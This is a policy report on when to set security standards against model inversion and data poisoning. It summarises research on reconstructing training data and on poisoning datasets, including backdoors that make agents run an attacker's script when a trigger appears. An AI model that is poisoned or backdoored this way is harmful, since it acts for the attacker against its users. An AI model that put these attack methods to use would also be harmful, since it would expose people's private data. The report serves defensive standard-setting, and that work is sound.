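# When to set security standards for machine learning: before or after inversion and poisoning attacks are widely exploited

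## What is being decided, and the terms needed to discuss it

In machine learning, an algorithm derives a program's rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. The developer gathers examples, called training data, and runs a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize its errors on those examples. A hospital might train a model on past patients' records to estimate a new patient's risk of a stroke. A company might train a chatbot on text from a very large number of web pages. The developer then deploys the model, which means people can send it new inputs, called queries, and get back a prediction, a confidence score or a passage of text.

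Attackers can interfere at either stage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur. In data poisoning, which occurs during training, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In model inversion, which occurs mostly during deployment, the attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs or parameters. Neither attack needs a mistake in the code, so the hospital's software can work as its programmers intended and still reveal information about a patient.

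Researchers have shown many times that inversion and poisoning attacks work. Governments, standards bodies and companies now have to decide whether to write security standards against them while most of the evidence comes from laboratories, or wait until real incidents show what needs fixing. To discuss that choice, we first need to define "standard" and "early".

### What a standard is, and how it comes to bind anyone

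The European Union's 2012 regulation on standardisation defines a standard narrowly, as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". The regulation recognises three international bodies: the International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union. European and national bodies sit below them.

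American practice is looser. Circular A-119, issued by the US president's budget office (OMB, 2016), tells federal agencies how to use standards. It counts definitions of terms, procedures, performance levels and test methods as standards, and includes documents that a government agency writes for its own use. This looser sense suits machine learning better, because some of the most influential documents come from NIST, a government agency whose guidance here is voluntary. This report therefore uses "standard" to mean a published document of agreed requirements or terms, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

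Committees write most standards. OMB expects such a committee to be open, to prevent any single interest from controlling it, to follow written procedures, to offer a way to appeal, and to decide by consensus, which OMB takes to mean general agreement and "not necessarily unanimity". Many committee members work for companies that will later have to comply with the standards.

A voluntary standard can become fully or partly binding in several ways. A regulator can cite it in a rule. OMB tells US agencies to use committee standards instead of their own, in both regulation and purchasing, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. European law has an intermediate form called the harmonised standard, which the European Commission requests to support a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with that law. A company may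 choose not to follow it, but must then prove compliance by other means. Public buyers can also write a standard into their tenders, which makes it a requirement for any company that wants the contract.

Private contracts can also impose a standard on firms, with less notice. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, requires ("shall") a developer that hires an outside provider to check that provider, but only recommends ("should") that the developer ensure the provider follows the same document. Even so, one large customer that follows the recommendation can impose the document on dozens of firms that never chose it.

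The publication date is therefore only one of the dates that matter. ETSI first published its text as a technical specification in April 2025 and then as a full European Standard that December, with national bodies due to withdraw any conflicting standards by the end of September 2026. A mistake in a voluntary document does little harm while firms can ignore it, but much more once a regulator or a big buyer has cited the document, and by then the committee may have moved on to other work.

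### Four kinds of document

Security standards differ in what they fix, and a single document often mixes several kinds.

A shared vocabulary fixes what words mean, which matters here because existing documents use different terms. ETSI defines model inversion as inferring sensitive information about the training data by analysing the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues' index of attacks on predictive systems has no entry under that name. It lists reconstruction, membership inference (telling whether a particular record was in the training data) and property inference (learning something about the training data as a whole). A hospital that asks about "model inversion" and a supplier that has tested for "reconstruction" may or may not mean the same thing.

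Process requirements specify what an organisation must do or record. Under the ETSI standard, developers who train on public data must document how they obtained it and where it came from. They should log at least the source, such as the address of each web page, and the date and time of collection. An auditor can check this by reading the log, without examining the model. This check is convenient but weak, because a developer can keep a complete and accurate log of data that has been poisoned.

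Outcome requirements specify what the system must withstand. ETSI's standard also includes one, which requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed and built to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". It sets no limit on how many queries the attacker may send or what share of the training data the attacker may control, and no threshold for how much leakage counts as failure. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same model and reach opposite verdicts. Elsewhere in the standard, ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a firm applies, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified duty to withstand attacks.

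Test methods specify how to measure security. A test for inversion would have to specify what access the tester gets, how many queries the tester can make, and how closely a recovered record must match the original to count as a leak. ETSI keeps its assessment guidance in a separate document, which lets a committee revise the tests without reopening the requirements.

OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open. This is good advice for fire doors, because fire doesn't adapt to the door's design, but it is harder to apply to machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the widely used algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist in parts of cryptography, so developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work in practice, and the next attack may defeat them. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit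 on how much any one record can change what a training process produces, is a partial exception on the privacy side. In a June 2026 announcement, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Under that model, passing an outcome test would be a provisional result, and the system would have to be tested again.

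### What counts as early

Four events mark the progress of an attack from idea to common crime:

1. Someone describes the attack, usually in a research paper with an experiment on the researchers' own model.
2. Someone demonstrates it on a real product, one that people use or pay for, without meaning harm.
3. An attacker exploits it once, against a real victim.
4. Attackers exploit it widely, with unrelated attackers hitting unrelated victims.

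Vassilev and colleagues date the first data poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Each attack has a separate timeline for each type of system, so an attack can be old for spam filters and new for chatbots. Discovery and exploitation can also happen together, as when a criminal finds the attack first.

An early standard is set after somebody has demonstrated the attack but before attackers exploit it widely. A reactive standard is set after real incidents and shaped by them. The first paper on a machine learning attack usually includes a working experiment, so the early period can begin when that paper is published. Wide exploitation provides stronger evidence than a demonstration, though. Researchers often give themselves full knowledge of the model and its training data, mainly, as Vassilev and colleagues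 explain, to test a system against the worst case. An attack that works only under those conditions may never affect a product whose owner keeps its internals private.

The definitions of early and reactive standards overlap between the first real incident and wide exploitation. Whether a standard written in that period is early or reactive depends on what its drafters worked from, not on its date. If they studied the incident and wrote rules to prevent a repeat, the standard is reactive, even if the attack is still rare. If they worked from research papers and would have written the same text without the incident, it is early. A standard that appears after wide exploitation and takes no account of it counts as late rather than early or reactive.

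Drafters also can only date the events they know about. ETSI notes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", so a committee may believe it is working before the first incident when it is not.

### Three hard cases

In October 2019 NIST published *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns et al., 2019), a draft glossary and classification of attacks intended to inform future standards. It drew on earlier surveys of the research literature rather than on incidents, so it was early, judged by its sources. Because it imposed no obligations, it could not be premature in the way that a requirement can. The worst likely result was that the terms would date, and they did. NIST replaced the draft in March 2023, finalised the replacement in January 2024 and issued a new edition in March 2025. A further draft, *Adversarial Machine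 Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is open for comment until December 18, 2026. It has a new index of attacks on agentic systems, meaning models that take actions as well as answer questions, according to NIST's announcement (2026). The 2019 glossary was early, but that does not show whether a duty to resist those attacks would have been early, or wise, in the same year.

A rule prompted by a laboratory demonstration counts as early, although in ordinary speech it is a reaction to the research. One example is the ETSI provision on logging public training data, which is justified by a risk that public data "might have been poisoned" and mentions no incident. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show who would bother to carry it out, against whom, or whether they would choose the method the researchers used. A committee writing an early standard has to guess these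 things, whereas one writing a reactive standard can draw on evidence from real attacks. The logging rule is unusually well suited to this uncertainty because its benefit comes after an incident. When someone reports a poisoned web page, a developer with a log can check whether that page was in the training data.

The remaining case is an old general rule that happens to cover a new attack. Access control, the practice of letting only authorised people read or change a file, is much older than any concern about poisoned models, but it still stops an intruder who wants to alter a hospital's training records. It seems better to call it neither an early nor a reactive standard against data poisoning, since its drafters had no such attack in mind. The decision to extend it to machine learning does have a date, so the extension can be early or reactive like any other rule. ETSI makes that decision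 explicitly when it requires developers and operators to review their access controls and find ways to secure models, data and training pipelines.

This accidental protection is limited. Access control doesn't stop an attacker from putting bad data on a public website for the developer to collect, or a paying customer from extracting training data through queries the customer is allowed to send. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that even if cryptographic methods keep data secret during training, the finished model may leak it. So a claim that existing security rules already deal with these attacks has to be checked for each route of attack, because the rules cover only some of them.

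### Why the answer depends on the kind of document

The four kinds of document need different knowledge, and that knowledge becomes available at different points.

| Kind of document | What the drafters need to know | When they can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | That the attacks exist and how they differ | From the first descriptions |
| Process requirement | Where in training or querying the attack gets in | From a working demonstration |
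| Test method | How to carry out the attack and what counts as success | From a working demonstration, with revision as attacks improve |
| Outcome requirement | How strong an attack to plan for, and whether any defence can meet it | Partly from incidents, unless mathematics supplies a limit |

An OMB rule of thumb points the same way, although it concerns how closely an agency should examine a standard before putting it into regulation, not when the standard should be written. Under it, standards that fix terminology or methods of measurement and testing, and that rest mainly on empirical work, ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that involve less objective judgments. This reasoning applies well to vocabulary but only partly to security test methods. A method for measuring the strength of steel stays valid for decades, whereas a model can pass a test built on last year's attack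 and still be broken by this year's.

The ETSI standard of December 2025 shows how timing can differ between parts of one standard, assuming neither attack was in wide use by then. Its definitions came rather late, six years after NIST's first draft glossary. Its logging rule and its duty to withstand attacks were both early. There was reason to set the logging rule early, because a developer that doesn't record where and when it collected a page may be unable to find out later. The duty to withstand attacks sets no threshold, so it is hard to see what a firm would do differently because of it.

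## Model inversion and what a rule against it could require

Setting a threshold for resisting model inversion requires knowing how the attack works. The attacker starts from a model's answer and looks for the input, or the missing part of an input, that best explains it. If the missing part has only a few possible values, the attacker can try them all. If it has many, as with the pixels of a photograph, the attacker starts with a rough guess and improves it gradually.

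### The first experiments

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes. Medical researchers publish models that suggest a starting dose. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, asked whether a stranger could use such a model to learn a patient's genes. They fitted a linear dosing model to the records of 2,644 patients and kept another 853 patients for comparison. Their attacker has the model, the patient's eventual stable dose and some background facts such as age, height, weight and race. The attacker also has two kinds of statistics that studies often publish: how common each value is among patients, and how large the model's errors tend to be. The attack then has five steps:

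1. List the variants of the gene that the patient could have. For a gene called VKORC1 there are three combinations.
2. Complete the patient's record with each variant in turn, trying every possible value for anything else that is unknown.
3. Run each completed record through the model and note the dose it predicts.
4. Give each record a weight, which is higher if the predicted dose fits the real one and if the record's values are common.
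5. Add up the weights for each variant and choose the variant with the largest total.

In symbols, the attacker chooses the variant t with the highest score:

score(t) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · … · p_d(x_d), summed over all candidate records x that contain t

Here y is the patient's real dose and f(x) is the dose the model predicts for record x. The term π(y, f(x)) is the probability of a real dose y when the model predicts f(x), and each p is the frequency of one value in the population.

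Always guessing the most common VKORC1 combination is right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, only about five percentage points below a model the researchers trained specifically to predict the gene. For another gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing the most common variant, because a linear model can't predict that gene well from dose and background.

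The attack on VKORC1 was only about three points more accurate for patients in the training data than for the 853 comparison patients. Most of the 22-point gain therefore came from the general link between the gene and the dose, which the model reveals about any warfarin patient. Even if a hospital left someone's record out of the training data, an attacker could still estimate that person's genotype almost as well. A rule that protects training data would address only the three-point difference.

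That remainder can be much larger. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack on decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys. These models sort people through a series of questions, and the hosting service also published how many respondents had followed each path. The attack used those counts to infer sensitive answers, such as whether a respondent had admitted to infidelity. It produced no false positives among people in the training data but was far less precise for people outside it.

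The same researchers also inverted face-recognition models. They trained three models on seven photographs of each of 40 people, and gave the attacker a model and a person's name. The attacker starts with a blank image and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence that the image shows that person. The attacker shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the confidence, and repeats. To judge the results, the researchers paid online workers to match each reconstructed image to one of five photographs, or to say that the person wasn't there. For the simplest model, the workers were right 75% of the time, and up to 87% of the time when the person was among the five. Random guessing would have scored under 20%. Reconstructing a face from that model took 1.4 seconds. Reconstructions from the larger networks took 11 to 21 minutes and were blurrier.

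### Membership inference, extraction and other neighbours

Membership inference attacks try to determine only whether a record was in the training data. In the version that *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced, the attacker already has the record and so learns nothing new about its contents, but confirming that it was in the training data can still do harm. For example, if a clinic trained the model only on HIV patients, confirmation reveals the person's diagnosis.

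Model inversion also differs from extraction of memorised text. A language model sometimes reproduces a passage from its training data word for word, so the attacker gets the original text. An inverted face is a likeness that the attacker has constructed, and it may match no photograph in the training data.

Some recent work on what is called inversion targets the data a model processes rather than the data it was trained on. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) studies models that turn a DNA sequence into a list of numbers for other software to use. The attacker trains another network to turn the numbers back into the sequence. The victim is whoever supplied the sequence, whether or not it was in the training data. ETSI's definition of model inversion mentions only training data, so it would not cover this attack. A rule based on that definition would not protect a clinic that shares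 these numbers in place of the DNA.

### Where attacks stand in 2026

Current attacks on face recognition use an image generator that produces only realistic faces, instead of adjusting raw pixels as earlier attacks did. They search for the generator settings whose output the target model most confidently labels as the victim. The attacker normally needs a copy of the model, not just the ability to query it, so these results apply most directly to models that developers release for download.

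Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, retested nine published defences, along with undefended models and models trained by common methods. They changed the standard attack in two ordinary ways, replacing the formula it optimises and making its initial steps ten times larger. On one widely used type of network, measured leakage rose in 25 of 26 cases. The share of targeted identities the attack revealed rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against another called Trap-MID. For undefended models, it reached 96.9% on the same set of faces.

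One defence, RoLSS, did keep leakage low on another set of faces, at 7.2%. But it recognised only 53.7% of ordinary test photographs from that set, against 84.5% for the undefended model, and a less accurate model has less information to leak.

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that inversion attacks on finished models often miss fine detail. But the range of targets has grown. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) includes image generators, from which attackers have recovered both training pictures and users' prompts. Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and whether criminals have used inversion is a separate question.

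### Coarser outputs and query limits

The least burdensome rule would require a model to reveal less with each answer. In the 2015 face experiment, the researchers rounded the model's confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, and the attack no longer produced a recognisable face. At 0.1 it produced no image at all. Rounding does little harm when the user only wants a name, but more when the user needs the score itself, as when a doctor has to compare a patient's stroke risk with a treatment threshold. An auditor could check compliance in an afternoon by sending queries and reading the answers.

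But Fredrikson and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the rounding. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes later work in which the model returns only a label. The attacker makes small changes to an input, watches when the label flips, and uses the flips to work out which way to move the input. Rounding also does nothing against someone who has downloaded the model.

A query limit slows the attacker instead. Without a copy of the face model, the 2015 attacker had to estimate the effect of each pixel by querying, which took about 20,600 queries per step. Attacking one of the larger networks took about 3,100 steps, or some 64 million queries. A limit of 10,000 queries a day would stretch that to more than 17 years. Attacking the simplest model took only about six steps, so the same limit would delay the attacker by less than two weeks. These counts come from a crude method, and a standard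 shouldn't treat them as the minimum for an attack.

A query limit is useless against the warfarin attack. An attacker who knows everything about the patient except one gene with three variants needs three queries, and an attacker who reads the model's coefficients in a medical journal needs none. No single limit would suit both models, so it's better to base each limit on how many values the secret could take. A limit burdens heavy legitimate users, such as a hospital that wants to score its whole patient list overnight. An auditor can easily confirm that a limit exists, but it's harder to confirm that one person can't get around it by opening 50 accounts.

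### Testing what leaks

A standard could instead require a tester to attack the model before release and set a maximum for how much the attack recovers. This outcome requirement would measure the harm itself, but the retests by Smith and colleagues show that a vulnerable model can pass. If a standard had named the usual attack with its usual settings and set a maximum of 15%, NegLS would have passed.

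The score also depends on who or what judges the reconstructed faces. Researchers usually use a separate face-recognition model, rather than people, to judge whether a face is recognisable. For one target model, the usual judge recognised the victim in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a judge trained to rely on more visible features did so in 90.1% of the same images. A usable test method would therefore have to use more than one judge and let the tester adapt the attack to the defence. This would make the test more expensive and more dependent on the tester's skill, so two laboratories may get different results.

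Smith and colleagues found that models which better resist adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause a mistake) tend to leak more recognisable faces. They leave open whether a practical defence can avoid this trade-off. Their evidence covers only face classifiers, but a standard that requires developers to withstand attacks of all kinds, as ETSI's does, may impose requirements that conflict.

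Testing for memorised text is more settled. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on its language model of that name, describes a typical test. The researchers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Another laboratory could repeat this at little expense, but it would need the training data, which the developer may not give to an outside auditor. A pass also shows only that the model doesn't reproduce its training text when prompted in this way.

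### Differential privacy: the definition and the bound

Differential privacy is the one candidate that comes with a proof. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. Let A be the training process, which includes some randomness, and let S be any set of possible results. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. The process is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

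P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one record can affect the result, and a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions to that limit. Developers of neural networks usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far any single example can move the model's parameters and adding random noise at every training step.

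The bound on an attacker follows directly. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether Alice's record was in the training data. Let D be the data with her record and D′ the data without it, and let S be all the results that would lead the attacker to answer yes. The left side is then the chance of a correct yes (the true-positive rate), and the probability on the right is the chance of a wrong yes (the false-positive rate). So

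true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table applies this to an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate, ignoring δ.

| ε | Largest share of members the attacker can identify |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

At this false-positive rate, the main bound exceeds 100% once ε passes about 4.6, so it no longer rules anything out. At ε = 8 it gives 2,981%. *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (2026) also states a companion bound with the two kinds of error swapped, but at ε = 8 that still allows up to 99.97%.

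Cyffers argues that people read too much into large values of ε, because the guarantee describes the worst case. Suppose a survey reports each person's true answer 75% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise. For a yes-or-no question, ε is about 1.1. If the answer is one of 3,790 emoji, ε is about 9.3, even though the true answer is still reported 75% of the time. The argument is fair for secrets with thousands of possible values, but it offers little reassurance about a gene with only three possible values.

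Differential privacy's guarantee also covers only part of inversion. It limits what the model reveals because Alice's record was in the data, but not what the model reveals about people like her. In the warfarin study, at an ε of 1 or less, the attack on VKORC1 did no better on training patients than on others, as expected from the theory. Its accuracy also fell to about five points above guessing. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that drop, which probably came from the noise making the dosing model worse.

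### What differential privacy costs, and how to check it

Fredrikson and colleagues then estimated how that noise would affect patients. They simulated a 90-day clinical trial that compared three ways of choosing the first dose: the usual fixed 10 mg, which reveals nothing about patients, the ordinary genetic model, and genetic models trained with differential privacy. Although simulated clinic visits corrected the dose in every group after the first days, private models with ε of 5 or below generally raised the risk of stroke, bleeding and death above that of the fixed dose, by up to 26%. The private models showed signs of helping patients only at ε of 20 or more, where the attack worked almost as well as on an unprotected model. No setting gave both safety and privacy. On this evidence, a rule requiring ε = 1 for all medical models in 2014 would have harmed people, but the simulation used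 a small dataset and the methods of that year, so its numbers don't carry over to today's models.

Current language models are much larger, and differential privacy still makes them substantially less accurate. Google trained VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, at ε of at most 2. The memorisation test above detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but did in every earlier Gemma model. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but not private. On easy science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. *VaultGemma* puts the model's usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. For images, Cyffers reports about 90% accuracy on a standard recognition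 test for the best ordinary model and 39.2% for a fully private one at ε = 8.

Private models score lower, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that such models also state more falsehoods. They trained an existing model further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on given topics, and checked each claim against the original. On recent AI topics, the original supported 37.7% of claims without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 (not a statistically significant drop) and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure before this extra training was 32.9%, so training at ε = 8 apparently brought no improvement on those topics. Both settings are too loose for the bound in the table to give any protection, so a developer could lose accuracy and still have no meaningful limit to show an auditor.

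An auditor can check a claim of differential privacy better than most security claims, though not by querying the model. The auditor mainly reads the training code and recalculates ε from the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps, all of which Google published for VaultGemma. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) covers this kind of review. An auditor can also try to prove the claim false. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) explains that an attack that beats the bound shows that the real privacy loss is higher. For example, if a tester reliably identifies 20% of training-set members at a 1% false-positive rate, ε must be at least 3, ignoring δ. If the attack doesn't beat the bound, the claim could still be false.

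The auditor also has to check what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For seven copies, the worst-case ε is 14, not 2. A private fact gets less protection the more web pages it appears on. A standard that required only "ε of at most 2" would let the developer choose what counts as one record.

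### Opinion 28/2024: an existing legal test

European law already has a test for leakage from models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to claim that a trained model is anonymous. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which issues opinions to keep national authorities consistent, when such a claim is justified. The board's answer, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), counts a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

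Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including the cost, the time and the technology available. They can expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach. This fits the evidence on inversion well, since an attack's success depends heavily on whether the attacker has a copy of the model. The "reasonably likely" test covers only people whose data the developer used, so it doesn't help the warfarin patient whose record was never in the training data.

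The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that authorities should look for, but it sets no value of ε and no maximum leakage rate, so two national authorities could disagree about what "insignificant" means for the same model. It also cautions that withstanding well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks, and the 2026 retests support this.

The opinion is firmer about records. A developer's records should ideally describe the attacks it planned for and the measures it took for each source of data, and show who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from these records that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything from the model.

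## Data poisoning and what a rule against it could require

Unlike model inversion, data poisoning requires no access to the finished model. The attacker only has to change something the developer will train on, such as a web page, a batch of emails or the readings from a factory's sensors.

### How a few examples change a model

During training, each example pulls the parameters towards values that fit it, and the model settles where the pulls balance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, worked out how far an attacker can shift that balance. For a model with one parameter, their basic result comes down to two lines:

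shift ≈ s · g / H

extra error on clean data ≈ ½ · H · shift²

Here s is the share of the training data that the attacker supplies, g is how strongly the poisoned examples pull on the parameter, and H is how sharply the error on clean data rises as the parameter moves away from its best value. Doubling the share doubles the shift and quadruples the extra error, so a very small share does very little general harm. In the language models that the researchers trained, the damage also grew as a power of the share, but the exponent was not a whole number, as the 2 in this formula is, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

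The approximation fails when H is close to zero, which may explain why some poisoning takes so little effort. If a string of characters appears in no clean document, the clean data can't counteract what the model learns about it from poisoned documents. An attacker may then be able to teach the model a response to that string without changing its results on clean data.

### General damage, chosen targets and backdoors

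Some attackers want the whole model to fail. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on it learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked real messages. Vassilev and colleagues note that simple versions of such attacks may need a large share of the training data, and that the owner can usually detect them because accuracy drops.

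Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few inputs, which the attacker picks in advance. Overall accuracy barely changes, so testing for a drop in accuracy, which catches general damage, is of little use. The attacker may not control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to the services that collect malware samples, and antivirus tools then label it.

A backdoor changes a model's output only when the input contains a trigger. In the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class they had chosen. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Other researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. A buyer who tests such a system on photographs without the trigger will not find the backdoor.

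### The price of a web-scale dataset in 2023

By 2023 hundreds of papers had shown what poisoned data does once it is in a dataset, but few had asked how an outsider would get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways. The first works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can serve different pictures from the same addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images.

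The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged who requested the pictures, without serving any. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or one in every 400,000. They chose only pictures hosted on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

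The second way to poison training data exploits Wikipedia's snapshots, which many developers train on. Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order twice a month, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied. Editors may soon undo the change, but it remains in the snapshot. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though account bans and limits on editing would lower the real figure. They didn't edit any articles, and they found no sign that anyone had tried the domain attack. These prices and loopholes date from 2022 and 2023, and the maintainers of six datasets have since added protection.

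### The 250-document study

Most research on language models assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text. That would make large models safer, since even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to plant. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also tried half and double that amount on the two smallest sizes.

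Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They then gave each trained model ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how garbled its continuations were.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the score for garbled text rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant visible nonsense. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The same held when the researchers trained finished models further (fine-tuning), even when they increased the clean examples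 from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study's backdoor only made models produce gibberish on cue, which is a nuisance at most. The researchers chose this behavior partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and in a side experiment extra clean training slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Leading commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

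### What the 2026 studies add

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful backdoor in agents that type commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training, pretraining on web text, and then carried out the later stages. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include.

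With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived three rounds of clean training. The largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. That share was 10.5% when the trigger was instead a rare string hidden in the material the agent read. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

But 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 short documents using the rare string, the dangerous command appeared for only 1.4% of requests in a single training run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the poison that reliably produced gibberish in the 250-document study. It would therefore be a mistake for a standard to set 250 documents as the strength of attack that every model must resist.

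Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters also seems to depend on the behaviour being trained. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden bias in favour of a chosen target, such as Catholicism. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000, so the result depended on the share.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much poison would reach the training data if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They simulated the posting, and multiplied three rates:

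- 3.4% of web pages had comments.
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software reduced the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of those survived the developer's filters.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not be enough.

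The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after clean training. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less. Their 709-million-parameter model kept under 15% of the effect, while their 65-million-parameter model kept about 40%. The teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently, and neither tested models above 4 billion parameters, so a committee can't yet assume that scale helps attackers or defenders.

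### Source records and hashes

A source record can help a developer find poisoned data, though it doesn't keep that data out. If the record gives the address and the date of collection, as ETSI's logging rule requires, the developer can compare it with public records of domain sales and pick out everything collected after a domain changed hands. The date is needed because the address stays the same after a sale. The record doesn't help much when an attacker posts poison in the comment section of an honest owner's site. An auditor also can't confirm what a page contained on a given day unless the developer kept a copy or a hash.

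A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. If the maintainer of an image list publishes a hash for each picture, users can discard any picture that doesn't match. This fully stops the expired-domain attack, provided the maintainer computes the hashes when collecting the pictures rather than when releasing the list. Domains can expire between the two. One dataset took nearly a year to assemble, and by the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought expired domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images.

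However, hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images five years later. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the hashes would have lost the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless.

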